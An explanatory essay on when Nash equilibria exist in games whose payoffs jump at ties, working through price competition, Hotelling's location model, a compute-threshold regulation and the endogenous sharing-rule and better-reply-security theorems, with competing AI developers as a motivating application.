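# Ties, discontinuous payoffs and the existence of equilibrium among competing AI developers

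## What a tie does to a payoff, and why equilibrium can then fail

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists use it to predict prices, bids and investments. Researchers have also used it to predict how safe companies that develop artificial intelligence will choose to be, how much they will spend and when they will release their systems. These predictions are usually Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a choice for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. The classical theorems that guarantee an equilibrium assume that a small change in anyone's choice has only a small effect on anyone's payoff.

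Competition often violates that assumption at a tie. Suppose a government will buy an AI system from whichever of two developers has the more capable model. A developer that is even slightly ahead gets the whole contract, and the other gets nothing. If the two are exactly level, the government needs another way to award the contract, such as a coin toss or an even split of the work. Economists call this a tie-breaking rule, or sharing rule. With either a coin toss or an even split, a tiny improvement by one of the tied developers raises its expected share from half the contract to all of it.

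Such jumps occur throughout economics. A bidder's payoff jumps when a slightly higher bid wins the auction, and a politician's jumps when a small shift in policy gains enough votes to win. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, gives both examples and adds that neither Nash's theorem nor its best-known extension covers them.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to deny or confess. In *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024), each gets −1 if both deny and −2 if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each suspect gets a higher payoff by confessing, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would be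 better off if both denied.

"Confess" is a pure strategy, meaning a single choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible choices, and a player who uses one cares about the expected payoff, which is the average weighted by those probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to another, so no equilibrium exists in pure strategies. The only equilibrium in mixed strategies has both players choosing each option with probability one third. To check that this is an equilibrium, it is enough to consider pure deviations, in which a player switches to a single choice. As Farina points out, if a randomised deviation raises a player's payoff, at least one of the choices in the mixture must raise it too.

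Prices, budgets and release dates can take infinitely many values. The existence theorems for games with such choices use terms that describe the shape of payoffs and strategy sets.

A payoff is continuous if it approaches its value at any given point as the players' choices approach that point. For example, an electricity bill at a constant rate per unit is continuous in the amount used. A delivery charge that is waived once an order reaches $50 is not continuous in the size of the order, because one more cent can change the total by several dollars.

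Upper semicontinuity is a weaker condition than continuity. An upper semicontinuous payoff may jump up on arrival at a point, but it never drops suddenly there. Suppose that passing an exam is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the pass mark is "50 or more", the payoff is upper semicontinuous, because a score rising towards 50 is worth 0 until it reaches 50, where it is worth 1. If candidates need "more than 50", the payoff is not upper semicontinuous, because a score falling towards 50 is worth 1 until it reaches 50, where it is worth 0.

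Compactness is a property of the set of choices. A set of numbers is compact if it has finite bounds and contains its limit points. The numbers from 0 to 10 inclusive form a compact set, and someone who wants the largest number can choose 10. If 10 is excluded, the set is no longer compact and has no largest number to choose. On a compact set, every upper semicontinuous payoff has a maximum.

Finally, quasiconcavity rules out separate peaks. A payoff is quasiconcave in a player's own choice if, for any given amount, the choices that yield at least that amount form a set without gaps. Profit that rises with price up to $6 and falls afterwards is quasiconcave. If profit is high for a budget product and for a luxury product but low for anything in between, there is a gap between the high-profit choices, so the payoff isn't quasiconcave.

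### The theorems and the step that breaks

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. In the proof, Nash uses lists of strategies, one for each player. One list "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second list, and an equilibrium is a list that counters itself.

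Nash's proof that such a list exists uses two facts. First, if two lists both counter a third, so does any blend of them, because a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. The set of lists that counter a given list is therefore convex, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Second, if a sequence of lists approaches a limit, and a matching sequence of lists that counter them also approaches a limit, then the second limit counters the first. In mathematical terms, the best-reply relation has a closed graph, which Nash derives from the continuity of the payoffs. Payoffs in a finite game are always continuous, because expected payoffs change gradually with the probabilities in a mixed strategy. Given these two facts, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list counters itself.

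Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to infinitely many choices. If every player's strategy set is compact and every payoff is continuous, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. Continuity has to be assumed here, and it ensures that each player has a best reply and that the graph of best replies is closed. A related theorem gives an equilibrium in pure strategies if the payoffs are also quasiconcave and the strategy sets convex.

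When payoffs jump, the argument can fail at either of those points. A player "may have no optimal reply", as Bich and Laraki (2017) put it in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, or the best choice may itself jump as the others change theirs. The threshold example below illustrates the lack of an optimal reply. A two-player game by Maurice Sion, which Reny recounts, illustrates the jump in the best choice. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets 1 by picking 0 when player 2 has picked ½ or less, or by picking 1 when player 2 has picked more than ½; otherwise player 1 gets 0. Player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's.

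Player 1 always has a best reply in this game. That reply is 1 when player 2 chooses 0.6, 0.51 or 0.501, and it stays 1 however close player 2's choice comes to ½ from above. When player 2 chooses exactly ½, the best reply is 0. So a sequence of best replies has a limit that is not a best reply, and the graph of player 1's best replies is not closed. The game has no pure equilibrium, because player 1 can get a payoff of 1 against any choice by player 2, and player 2 can keep player 1's payoff at 0 against any choice by player 1. It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose 0 and 1 with probability one half each. Player 1's expected payoff is then ½, and neither player can do better by changing strategy.

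### One firm and a compute threshold

Mixed strategies do not always come to the rescue, and a single firm is enough to show it. With one player, an equilibrium is simply a best choice. Let a firm choose an amount of training compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into building a model, on a scale from 0 to 12. Its profit in millions equals the amount it chooses, except that a regulation imposes a fixed compliance cost of 4 million once compute reaches a threshold K = 10. (Some AI laws attach duties to a compute threshold in roughly this way.)

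Suppose the regulation covers models trained with "K or more", where K is 10. A choice of 9 earns 9 million, 9.9 earns 9.9 million, and 9.99 earns 9.99 million. At 10 the cost begins and profit falls to 6 million. Profit rises again above the threshold, but only to 8 million at the top of the scale. The firm can get as close to 10 million as it likes but never reach it. No choice is best, because any choice below K can be improved by moving slightly closer to K, and every choice at or above K earns less than a choice of 9.

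If the regulation instead covers models trained with "more than K", K is the best choice, because it earns 10 million and every other choice earns less. The two versions of the rule differ only in how they treat a compute level of exactly 10. Under "more than K", profit jumps from just over 6 to 10 as compute falls to the threshold, and it is upper semicontinuous. Under "K or more", profit drops from almost 10 to 6 as compute rises to the threshold.

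Randomising does not give the firm a best strategy under the "K or more" rule either. The expected profit from any mixed strategy is an average of amounts below 10 million, so it equals m million for some m below 10. A compute level halfway between m and 10 is certain to earn more than that. No mixed strategy can therefore be best, and since no pure strategy is best, the firm has no best strategy.

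In practice, a single firm could train a model just under the threshold and ignore the last fraction of a million. This works less well for several competitors, because what counts as "just under" or "just over" for one of them depends on what the others choose, and they may all keep changing their choices.

A jump does not always remove the best choice, either. In *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs*, McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2009) consider a player who chooses x between 0 and 1 and gets a payoff of (x − ½)², except at x = 0, where the payoff is zero. As x shrinks towards 0, the payoff approaches ¼ and then drops to zero at 0, much as the firm's profit does at K. But the payoff at x = 1 is exactly ¼, so x = 1 is the player's best choice.

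### Two firms that compete on price

The standard example of a jump at a tie goes back to the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model of price competition. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs each $2 a unit to make. Each of 100 customers buys one unit from the cheaper firm if its price is at most $10, and the customers split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both firms charge $6, each serves 50 customers at a margin of $4 and earns $200. If one firm cuts its price by one cent, to $5.99, it serves all 100 customers and earns $399, nearly twice as much. If it instead raises its price by one cent, to $6.01, it earns nothing.

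In *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms* (1986), Maskin calls payoffs in such markets "inherently discontinuous" and notes that the standard existence results therefore do not apply. Upper semicontinuity also fails. If one firm charges $6 and its rival's price falls towards $6, the firm earns $400 until the prices meet, when it earns $200. A firm also has no best reply to a rival charging $6, because any price below $6 is worse than one slightly closer to $6, while $6 itself brings in only half the customers.

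Yet the game has an equilibrium, in which both firms charge $2 and earn nothing. A firm that raises its price loses its customers and still earns nothing, and a firm that lowers its price sells at a loss. No other pair of prices will do:

- If the lower price is below $2, a firm that charges it makes a loss and would do better to withdraw to $2.
- If one firm charges $2 and the other charges more, the cheaper firm can raise its price a little, keep all the customers and make a profit.
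- If both prices are above $2, at least one firm can gain by undercutting the other slightly, or by coming down to $10 if both have priced themselves out of the market.

An equilibrium still exists because the jump in payoff falls to zero at the equilibrium price. At a common price p, the tie-breaking rule moves 50 customers from one firm to the other, and they are worth 50 × (p − 2) dollars. They are worth $200 at a price of $6 but nothing at $2, so at $2 neither firm minds who serves them. This depends on the firms having equal costs. If their costs differ, the choice of tie-breaking rule matters. *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2000) shows that, under realistic assumptions, pricing at marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is the only equilibrium even when firms can use mixed strategies.

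Maskin points out that ties of this sort also move customers from one firm to the other without changing the total. At $6 the two firms earn $400 between them whether the customers split evenly or all go to one firm. Several later existence theorems rely on this, because it means that when one player's payoff suddenly falls, another's rises.

A game with discontinuous payoffs may or may not have an equilibrium. McLennan and colleagues list well-known games that have such payoffs and still have pure equilibria, including price competition, quantity competition with fixed costs and various auctions. Bich and Laraki point to others that have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, including certain three-player contests over who moves first and certain auctions in which the bidders' private information is correlated.

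### Why existence matters

Predicting what self-interested competitors will do presupposes an equilibrium. If there is none, then in any predicted combination of choices, at least one competitor would gain by choosing differently. A claim such as "more competition will make developers less careful" typically compares the equilibrium under weak competition with the one under strong competition, so it has no content if either equilibrium does not exist.

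The mistake is easy to make because the usual method of finding an equilibrium yields an answer whether or not an equilibrium exists. A modeller writes down each player's payoff, sets its derivative with respect to that player's own choice to zero, and solves the resulting equations, called the first-order conditions. At the solution, no player gains from a small change, but a player might still gain from a large one, particularly one that crosses a jump in the payoff.

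Harold Hotelling's 1929 model is the classic case. Two sellers stand on a road of length ℓ, at distances a and b from opposite ends. Customers are spread evenly along the road and buy from whichever seller is cheaper after adding travel costs of c per unit of distance. The product costs nothing to make. The first-order conditions give prices of c(ℓ + (a − b)/3) for the first seller and c(ℓ − (a − b)/3) for the second. Hotelling inferred that the sellers would move together towards the middle of the road.

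d’Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling’s “Stability in Competition”*, checked whether those prices form an equilibrium. Take a road of 10 km with 100 customers, a travel cost of $1 per km, and sellers 4 km from either end, which puts them 2 km apart. The formula gives both a price of $10, and each serves 50 customers and earns $500. But if one of them drops to just under $8, even the customers on the far side of the rival find it worth travelling the extra 2 km. The price cutter gets all 100 customers and earns almost $800. The formula's prices are not an equilibrium.

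When the sellers are 2 km from either end, 6 km apart, the same move requires a price just under $4 and brings in less than $400, so the formula holds. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that, for symmetric locations, it holds only if each seller is no further than a quarter of the road's length from their own end. If the sellers are closer together than that, they have no equilibrium in pure strategies unless they are at the same spot, where Bertrand's result returns and the price falls to cost.

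This invalidated Hotelling's conclusion that sellers drift to the middle, because his argument relied on prices that stop being an equilibrium well before the sellers get there. Hotelling had noticed that the formula fails for some locations, but the other prices he proposed for those cases were not an equilibrium either. Pitchik and Osborne (1987) note in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition* that William Vickrey had pointed out the problem in 1964. When d'Aspremont and colleagues made travel costs rise with the square of the distance, they found an equilibrium for every pair of locations, and in that version the sellers move as far apart as they can.

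Economists have developed three responses to ties. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, treat the tie-breaking rule as one of the unknowns and prove that some rule always gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Reny takes the rule as given and asks whether, near every combination of choices that is not an equilibrium, some player has a strategy that yields more even if the others shift slightly. The third response is to change the model, either by adding a little noise to the outcome, which removes exact ties, or by allowing only finitely many choices, so that Nash's original theorem applies.

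## The view that the tie-breaking rule belongs to the solution: Simon and Zame

Models of where shops locate usually assume that each customer goes to the nearest shop. This determines how many customers each shop gets when the shops are in different places. If two shops are in the same place, every customer is equally far from both, so the assumption doesn't determine how customers divide between them. Bich and Laraki (2017) observe in *Externalities in Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules* that any division is then plausible. A modeller who splits the customers equally is adding another assumption, often justified only by symmetry.

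Simon and Zame argue that payoffs typically jump because the underlying problem leaves something undetermined. They conclude that a model should list the payoffs that are possible at a tie and leave the choice among them open. A solution is then a tie-breaking rule together with a strategy for each player, where the strategies form a Nash equilibrium under that rule. The rule summarises what people outside the model do, such as the customers at the shared corner. Economists treat prices in much the same way. They solve for a price at which buyers and sellers have no reason to change their plans, instead of fixing it beforehand.

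On this view, when a game has no equilibrium under an equal split, the equal split may be the problem. If another division is just as plausible and gives an equilibrium, the modeller had no good reason to rule it out.

### Two psychologists and a state border

In Simon and Zame's example, which Bich and Laraki set out in full, two psychologists choose where to practise along a road of length 4. The part from 0 to 3 is in California and the part from 3 to 4 is in Oregon. One psychologist may practise only in California and the other only in Oregon, but both may locate at the border. Clients are spread evenly along the road and go to whichever practice is nearer. If the Californian is at x and the Oregonian is at y, further along the road, the Californian serves everyone up to the midpoint, a stretch of length (x + y)/2, and the Oregonian serves the rest. A tie can occur only if both choose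 the border.

If they then split the clients equally, with 2 units of road each, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. The border is the Oregonian's best location whatever the Californian does. If the Californian is at 2, for example, the Oregonian gets 1.5 at the border and 1.4 at 3.2. If the Californian is at the border, the Oregonian gets 2 there and less than 1 anywhere else. So in any equilibrium the Oregonian is at the border with certainty. The Californian then gets 2.95 by locating at 2.9 and 2.995 by locating at 2.99, but only 2 at the border, so no location is best. Randomising does not help, for the same reason it did not help the firm facing a compute threshold.

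Now suppose the Californian gets 3 units at a tie and the Oregonian gets 1. Each gets less anywhere else than at the border, so both choose the border and neither can gain by moving. The division also has a natural meaning, since each psychologist serves the clients in their own state.

No other division gives an equilibrium. If the Californian's share at a tie is below 3, the argument against the equal split still applies. If it is above 3, the Californian always prefers the border, and the Oregonian has no best reply, because locating at the border brings less than 1 while locating just beyond it brings almost 1.

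### The theorem

Simon and Zame's theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists in a very large class of games. These games have finitely many players, and each player's strategy set is a compact metric space, meaning a compact set with a measure of distance between choices. A profile lists one choice for each player. The model assigns to each profile s a set Q(s) of possible payoff vectors, each containing one payoff per player. A map like Q, which assigns a set to each point, is called a correspondence.

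The correspondence Q has to meet these conditions:

- Q(s) is never empty.
- Q(s) is convex, so that any average of two possible payoff vectors is also possible.
- The graph of Q is compact. Payoffs stay within fixed bounds, and if a sequence of profiles and possible payoffs approaches a limit, the limiting payoffs are possible at the limiting profile.

The theorem states that Q then has a measurable selection q such that the game with payoffs q has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. A selection picks one vector q(s) from each set Q(s), and measurability ensures that expected payoffs are well defined. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) restates the theorem for a correspondence that is bounded, upper hemicontinuous and compact-valued, which is equivalent to the condition on the graph.

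In the psychologists' game, Q(s) contains a single vector at every profile except the border tie, where it can contain every division of the 4 units. When the price-setting firms with equal costs tie at $6, the $400 profit can be divided between them in any way.

Many models already specify a single payoff at every profile. For these, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) describe a standard way to construct Q in *All Games Have Equilibria*. At each profile, Q contains the stated payoffs, every limit of the payoffs at nearby profiles, and all averages of these vectors. If the psychologists' model starts with an equal split, this produces every division at the border from 2:2 to 3:1. Bich and Laraki conclude that the new rule leaves the original payoffs unchanged wherever they are continuous. They also conclude that if the players' total payoff is continuous, the new rule changes only how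 that total is divided.

The theorem doesn't require quasiconcave payoffs, but the equilibrium strategies may be mixed. Bich and Laraki proved a version for pure strategies that does require quasiconcave payoffs. It also requires the payoffs at each profile to be a limit of payoffs at nearby profiles, without averaging. Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame extended the original theorem to players with private information.

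### How the proof finds a rule

The proof builds the rule from finite games, to which Nash's theorem applies. It starts with any selection from Q, such as the equal split, and restricts each player to finitely many choices. If the psychologists can choose only locations 0.1 apart, the Oregonian locates at the border and gets 1.05, while the Californian locates at 2.9 and gets 2.95. If the locations are 0.01 apart, the Californian moves to 2.99, and the payoffs are 1.005 and 2.995.

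As the choices become ever more closely spaced, some sequence of these finite equilibria converges, in both mixed strategies and payoffs, because the strategy sets and the graph of Q are compact. In the example's limit, both psychologists are at the border, where the Californian gets 3 and the Oregonian gets 1. These payoffs differ from the equal split selected at the start, which would give them 2 each there.

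The proof therefore replaces that selection with a rule taken from the limit. Roughly, the new rule gives each profile the average payoff that the finite equilibria produced close to it. This average belongs to Q at almost every profile that the limiting strategies produce, because Q has a compact graph, so it contains the limits of nearby payoffs, and convex values, so it also contains averages of those limits. Convexity matters when the players randomise in the finite games and each is sometimes slightly ahead. In the limit they are exactly level, and the new rule is a lottery with the same odds.

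The next step is to check that the limiting strategies are best replies. In a finite equilibrium, all the choices a player uses have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. This equality still holds in the limit for all of a player's choices except a set that has probability zero under the limiting strategy.

Some of those exceptional choices may give a player a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. The proof therefore changes the rule once more, so that whenever exactly one player makes such a choice, that player receives the lowest payoff that Q allows at that profile. The change does not affect the equilibrium payoffs, because these choices have probability zero.

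It also removes every gain from deviating. Since the graph of Q is compact, the lowest possible payoff may drop suddenly at a profile, but it cannot jump up there. If a player could still gain by deviating, even at the lowest possible payoffs, then a nearby deviation would gain in some sufficiently fine finite game, whatever selection applied there. This is impossible because the players of that finite game are in equilibrium.

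The psychologists' game does not need this last correction. In games that need it, the rule gives a player who deviates the lowest payoff the model permits. Khan and colleagues object to a related feature of the method. The lottery that determines payoffs after a deviation can differ from the one used in equilibrium, whereas in an ordinary game the same payoff function applies to both.

### Price competition with unequal costs

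The two firms again compete for 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $10, but firm A's cost is now $2 a unit and firm B's is $4. If the firms split the customers evenly at ties, no pair of prices is an equilibrium. Undercutting brings the price down towards $4, below which B would sell at a loss. If both firms charge $4, A serves 50 customers and earns $100. At $3.99 A would serve all 100 and earn $199, and at $3.995 it would earn $199.50. A has no best price, because for any price below $4 there is a higher one, still below $4, that earns more.

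Suppose instead that every customer buys from A when both firms charge $4. A then earns $200. If A charged less, it would earn less from the same customers, and if it charged more, it would lose them all. B earns nothing and can do no better. The prices are therefore an equilibrium. This requires every customer to buy from A. If only 90 did, A would earn $180 and could earn almost $200 by undercutting B slightly.

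The rule matters only when both firms charge $4. Neither firm can create a tie at $7 by changing only its own price from $4, so how customers divide there does not affect the equilibrium. The theorem therefore allows a rule under which customers split evenly at $3.99 and at $4.01 but all choose A at exactly $4. It is hard to imagine real customers behaving like that, especially since they have no reason to know which firm has the lower costs.

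In this market, however, an equilibrium exists without any special rule. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, criticises the common claim that one must favour the low-cost firm at ties, restrict prices to a grid or settle for approximate equilibria. In Blume's equilibrium, the firms split the customers evenly at a tie. A charges $4, and B picks a price uniformly at random from a short interval that starts at $4.

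Blume assumes that demand falls as the price rises, but the equilibrium is just as easy to check with 100 fixed customers. Let B's interval run from $4 to $5. If A charges $4, it is almost certain to be the cheaper firm and earns $200. If A charges $4.10, its margin rises to $2.10, but B undercuts it with probability 0.1, so its expected profit falls to 100 × 2.10 × 0.9 = $189. A price of 4 + t dollars, with t between 0 and 1, yields 100(2 + t)(1 − t), which is largest at t = 0. A therefore has no reason to raise its price, and a lower price would only reduce its margin. B earns nothing but can't do better, because a price below $4 would bring a loss and a price above $4 would bring no customers.

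B's random price gives A a reason not to charge more than $4, and an exact tie has probability zero, so the rule for ties never comes into play. (Khan and colleagues list price competition with unequal costs among the games that have only approximate equilibria in ordinary mixed strategies. Blume's construction is a counterexample.)

Blume's game has other equilibria, with prices between $2 and $4, in which B names a price below its own cost and relies on A to take all the customers. B's strategy in those equilibria is weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, shows under mild assumptions that if the firms avoid weakly dominated strategies, A sells to the whole market at B's cost in every equilibrium. So the special rule gives the right prediction here, but the prediction doesn't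 depend on it.

### When something already settles the tie

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule, which need not be the rule in force. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (2011) applies it to simultaneous first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder for each item wins it and pays their own bid, and concludes that a mixed equilibrium exists for some randomised tie-breaking rule. This is useful to a seller who is still designing the auction, but if the seller has already announced that a coin toss will break ties, the theorem does not establish that the auction has an equilibrium.

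Khan and colleagues object that the tie-breaking rule is an essential part of an auction's specification. They write of such rules, "To change them is to analyze a different game." Reny raised a similar objection, which Jackson and Swinkels (1999) quote and dispute in *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games*. Jackson and Swinkels argue that endogenous rules describe the correct limit of games with finitely many possible bids, and that a fixed rule applied at the limit can misrepresent what happens in those games.

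The price example supports them. If prices must be in whole cents and customers split evenly at ties, there is an equilibrium in which A charges $3.99, B charges $4, and A serves everyone. As the smallest unit of money shrinks, A's price approaches $4, and A still serves everyone. "All customers go to A at $4" is then shorthand for A charging slightly less than B. On this reading, the rule describes A's behaviour rather than customers' preferences. The 3:1 division at the border likewise represents a Californian who locates just inside the state.

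Bich and Laraki make this reading precise with the idea of an approximate equilibrium. This is the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles and their payoffs, along which the most any player can gain by deviating shrinks to zero. They prove that every approximate equilibrium is an exact equilibrium under some sharing rule.

The converse is false, so the reply doesn't cover every solution the theorem allows. In an example that Khan and colleagues adapt from Stinchcombe, one player picks a number from 0 to 1 and gets that number as a payoff, except that 0 gives 2. The player should pick 0. But numbers close to 0 give payoffs close to 0, so the method permits a rule that replaces the 2 with 0. Under that rule the player picks 1 and gets 1, even though picking 0 in the original game guarantees 2. This solution is not the limit of nearly optimal behaviour, because a player picking numbers near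 1 could always gain about 1 by switching to 0.

The example contains no tie. The payoff jumps at one of the player's own choices, 0, and the model specifies the payoff there. The proof can still miss that payoff, because a finite set of choices can come arbitrarily close to every number without including 0.

The firm with the compute threshold is a milder case. Under the "K or more" rule, the method may replace the firm's profit at K with the limit from below, which makes K the firm's best choice. This misstates the law, which imposes the compliance cost at K, but the resulting prediction is nearly right because the firm can come as close to K as it likes.

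The error is more serious when a tie itself has physical consequences. Suppose two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, unable to see each other, and each chooses an arrival time between 0 and 1 minute. The first to arrive crosses and gets 1, while the other waits and gets 0. If they arrive at the same moment, they collide and each gets −10. If one driver arrives slightly earlier than the other, the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 1), so at a tie Q must include both of these and their average. The method therefore allows a coin toss in place of the collision. Both drivers arriving at time 0 is then an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of ½ each.

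On the real bridge, that pair of choices causes a crash, and either driver would do better to arrive later. In the pure equilibria of the actual game, one driver arrives at time 0 and the other at any later time. If a modeller insists that a tie can only end in a collision, the graph of Q is not compact and the theorem does not apply.

The case for an endogenous rule is therefore strong for the shared street corner, where the model leaves the division open and any division is feasible, but weak for the bridge, where physics determines the outcome. The case is of intermediate strength when a contract or statute fixes the rule. The modeller can't choose another, but a rule taken from the limit may still describe competitors who stop just short of a tie.

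Khan and colleagues change the strategies rather than the payoffs. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies need only be finitely additive. Ordinary probability is countably additive, so if a series of shrinking intervals has no point in common, their probabilities must fall to zero. Without that requirement, a strategy can give probability 1 to every interval just below a point and probability 0 to the point itself. In their version of the location game, with a road of length 1 and a border at 0.8, one competitor chooses "just under 0.8" in this sense, and the payoffs are 0.8 and 0.2. The equal split at the border stays in place. But nobody could carry out such a strategy. Any actual location below 0.8 would be too far from the border, because the strategy gives probability 1 to the interval between that location and the border.

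### When every rule gives the same equilibria

The dispute over the right tie-breaking rule does not matter if the equilibria are the same under every rule. Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *Invariance of the equilibrium set of games with an endogenous sharing rule*, give conditions for this and apply their results to elections, contests and price competition between firms with convex costs, meaning that each further unit costs at least as much to produce as the one before. When these conditions hold, the equilibrium that Simon and Zame's theorem establishes under some rule is also an equilibrium under the rule in force.

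An equilibrium can survive a change in the tie-breaking rule. If ties have probability zero in the equilibrium, the change does not affect the equilibrium payoffs. The equilibrium could then fail only if the new rule let a player gain by moving onto a tie. That cannot happen if the player could always do almost as well by stopping just short of the tie or going just past it, because those moves were already available under the old rule and brought no gain.

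Blume's equilibrium passes this test. Whatever A charges, it has zero probability of exactly matching B's random price. B could guarantee a tie by charging $4, but it makes no profit at that price, so its share of customers is irrelevant. The equilibrium in which both firms charge exactly $4 fails because it needs every customer to go to A. The market's set of equilibria is therefore not invariant to the tie-breaking rule, but an equilibrium exists under every rule.

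The psychologists' game has no such protection, because a tie is certain in its only solution and only one division of the tie supports that solution. If a licensing board imposed an equal split at the border, Simon and Zame's theorem would still be true but would not give the psychologists an equilibrium. When the tie-breaking rule is fixed and the equilibria depend on it, existence has to be proved from the payoffs as they stand, as in Reny's theorem. Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games*, show that the two theorems' conditions are incomparable, so neither theorem contains the other.

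## The view that the rule is given and the payoffs must pass a test: Reny

When an announcement or a statute has already fixed the rule for ties, anyone predicting what competitors will do has to treat that rule as part of the game. A modeller comparing rules also has to take each one as given. To find out whether bidders would bid more if a coin toss replaced some other rule, the modeller needs the equilibria under each rule, and a theorem cannot supply them if the rule is determined as part of the solution.

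The alternative to Simon and Zame's approach is to leave the payoffs as they are and look for conditions that guarantee an equilibrium despite their jumps. The drawback is that a game may not meet the conditions, in which case the theorems don't show whether it has an equilibrium. One can take the rule as given without rejecting endogenous rules. Reny, who proved the central theorem for fixed payoffs, calls it "entirely reasonable" to let the model determine how customers split between two equally cheap firms.

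### From the sum of payoffs to better-reply security

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published the pioneering theorem on mixed equilibria in 1986. Their main condition is that the sum of the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous, even if the individual payoffs are not. Price competition between firms with equal costs meets this condition because a tie leaves their total profit unchanged.

They add two conditions, which Reny describes informally. Payoffs may jump only where players' choices match in some way, as when prices are equal. And a player who replaces a choice with a random draw from a small interval around it must lose almost nothing, whatever the other players do.

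The random draw is useful because it leaves the player's strategy without atoms, which are single choices that a mixed strategy plays with positive probability. The two price-setting firms with equal costs, for example, earn $200 each when both charge $6. If one of them instead draws its price at random from between $5.98 and $6.02, it undercuts its rival half the time and earns $199.50 on average. If the rival then cuts its price by a hundredth of a cent, the randomising firm loses about $1 of expected profit, whereas a firm charging exactly $6 would lose all $200.

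In 1987 Leo Simon, who later proved the theorem with Zame, weakened the condition that the sum of payoffs be upper semicontinuous. He required only that whenever one player's payoff drops suddenly at a point, another's rises, even if the gain is smaller than the loss. This property is now called reciprocal upper semicontinuity. In an example of Reny's, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Both get 0 unless both pick 1, in which case player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1. The sum falls from 0 to −1 at that point, so it is not upper semicontinuous, but Simon's condition holds because player 2 gains. The condition suits games in which a tie moves a prize from one competitor to another. It is less clearly suited to a race between AI teams, where a tie might change the risk of a disaster that hurts them all.

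Besides limiting the drops in payoff, an existence proof needs good replies to stay good when opponents change their strategies slightly. A player can secure a payoff at a profile if some strategy yields at least that payoff even after such changes. A game is payoff secure if, at every profile, every player can secure an amount as close as desired to their current payoff. The strategy that secures this amount may differ from the one the player is using.

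Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999) combined the two halves in a single condition, better-reply security. The condition concerns any profile x that is not an equilibrium, and any sequence of profiles that approaches x while the players' payoffs approach a list of amounts v. Because payoffs can jump, v may differ from the payoffs at x. The game is better-reply secure if, for every such x and v, some player can secure more at x than their entry in v.

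Payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity together imply this condition, by a short argument from Bich and Laraki. Suppose no player can secure more than their entry in v. Then, by payoff security, no player's payoff at x is above that entry. If some player's payoff were below it, that payoff would drop in the limit at x while nobody else's rose, which reciprocal upper semicontinuity rules out. So the payoffs at x equal v. If a player could gain by deviating from x, payoff security would let them secure nearly all of that gain, and so more than their entry in v. We supposed that no player can do this, so x is an equilibrium.

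Reny's theorem states that a better-reply secure game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is bounded and quasiconcave in their own choice. The theorem also applies to a game's mixed extension, in which players choose mixed strategies and receive expected payoffs. The mixed extension's strategy sets are convex, and its payoffs are quasiconcave because the expected payoff from a blend of two mixed strategies is a weighted average of the payoffs from each. A game with compact strategy sets and bounded, measurable payoffs therefore has a mixed equilibrium whenever its mixed extension is better-reply secure, even if the original game's payoffs are not quasiconcave.

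### Prices, locations and bids

Price competition with equal costs passes Reny's test. A firm making a profit can secure almost all of it by lowering its price a little. A firm earning nothing or making a loss can secure zero by charging $2, its cost. The game is therefore payoff secure. When prices meet, customers only move between firms, so reciprocal upper semicontinuity also holds. Profit is quasiconcave in a firm's own price, so Reny's theorem gives a pure equilibrium, the familiar one at $2.

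The definition lets a different player do the securing for each list v, and this game could not satisfy it otherwise. Suppose both firms charge $6 and each considers a cut to $5.90. At the nearby prices of $5.99 and $6, the cut would raise the profit of the firm charging $6 from nothing to $390, but lower the other firm's from $399 to $390. If the firms swap prices, the other one gains. Some firm therefore gains from the cut at every nearby pair of prices, but it is not always the same firm.

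If firm A's cost is $2 and firm B's is $4, with an even split at ties, the game is still payoff secure, but reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails when both firms charge $4. A's profit drops there from almost $200 to $100, while B, which has no margin at that price, gains nothing. Better-reply security fails at the same point, because ($4, $4) is not an equilibrium, yet A cannot secure more than $200 there and B cannot secure more than zero. If every tied customer goes to A instead, A's profit no longer drops, both conditions hold and the theorem applies.

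The psychologists on the state border fail for the opposite reason. Together they always serve all 4 units of road, so one's payoff can't drop without the other's rising. But under an equal split, the Oregonian gets 2 when both are at the border and only about 1 if the Californian moves slightly west. The Oregonian has no location that secures more than about 1, so the game is not payoff secure.

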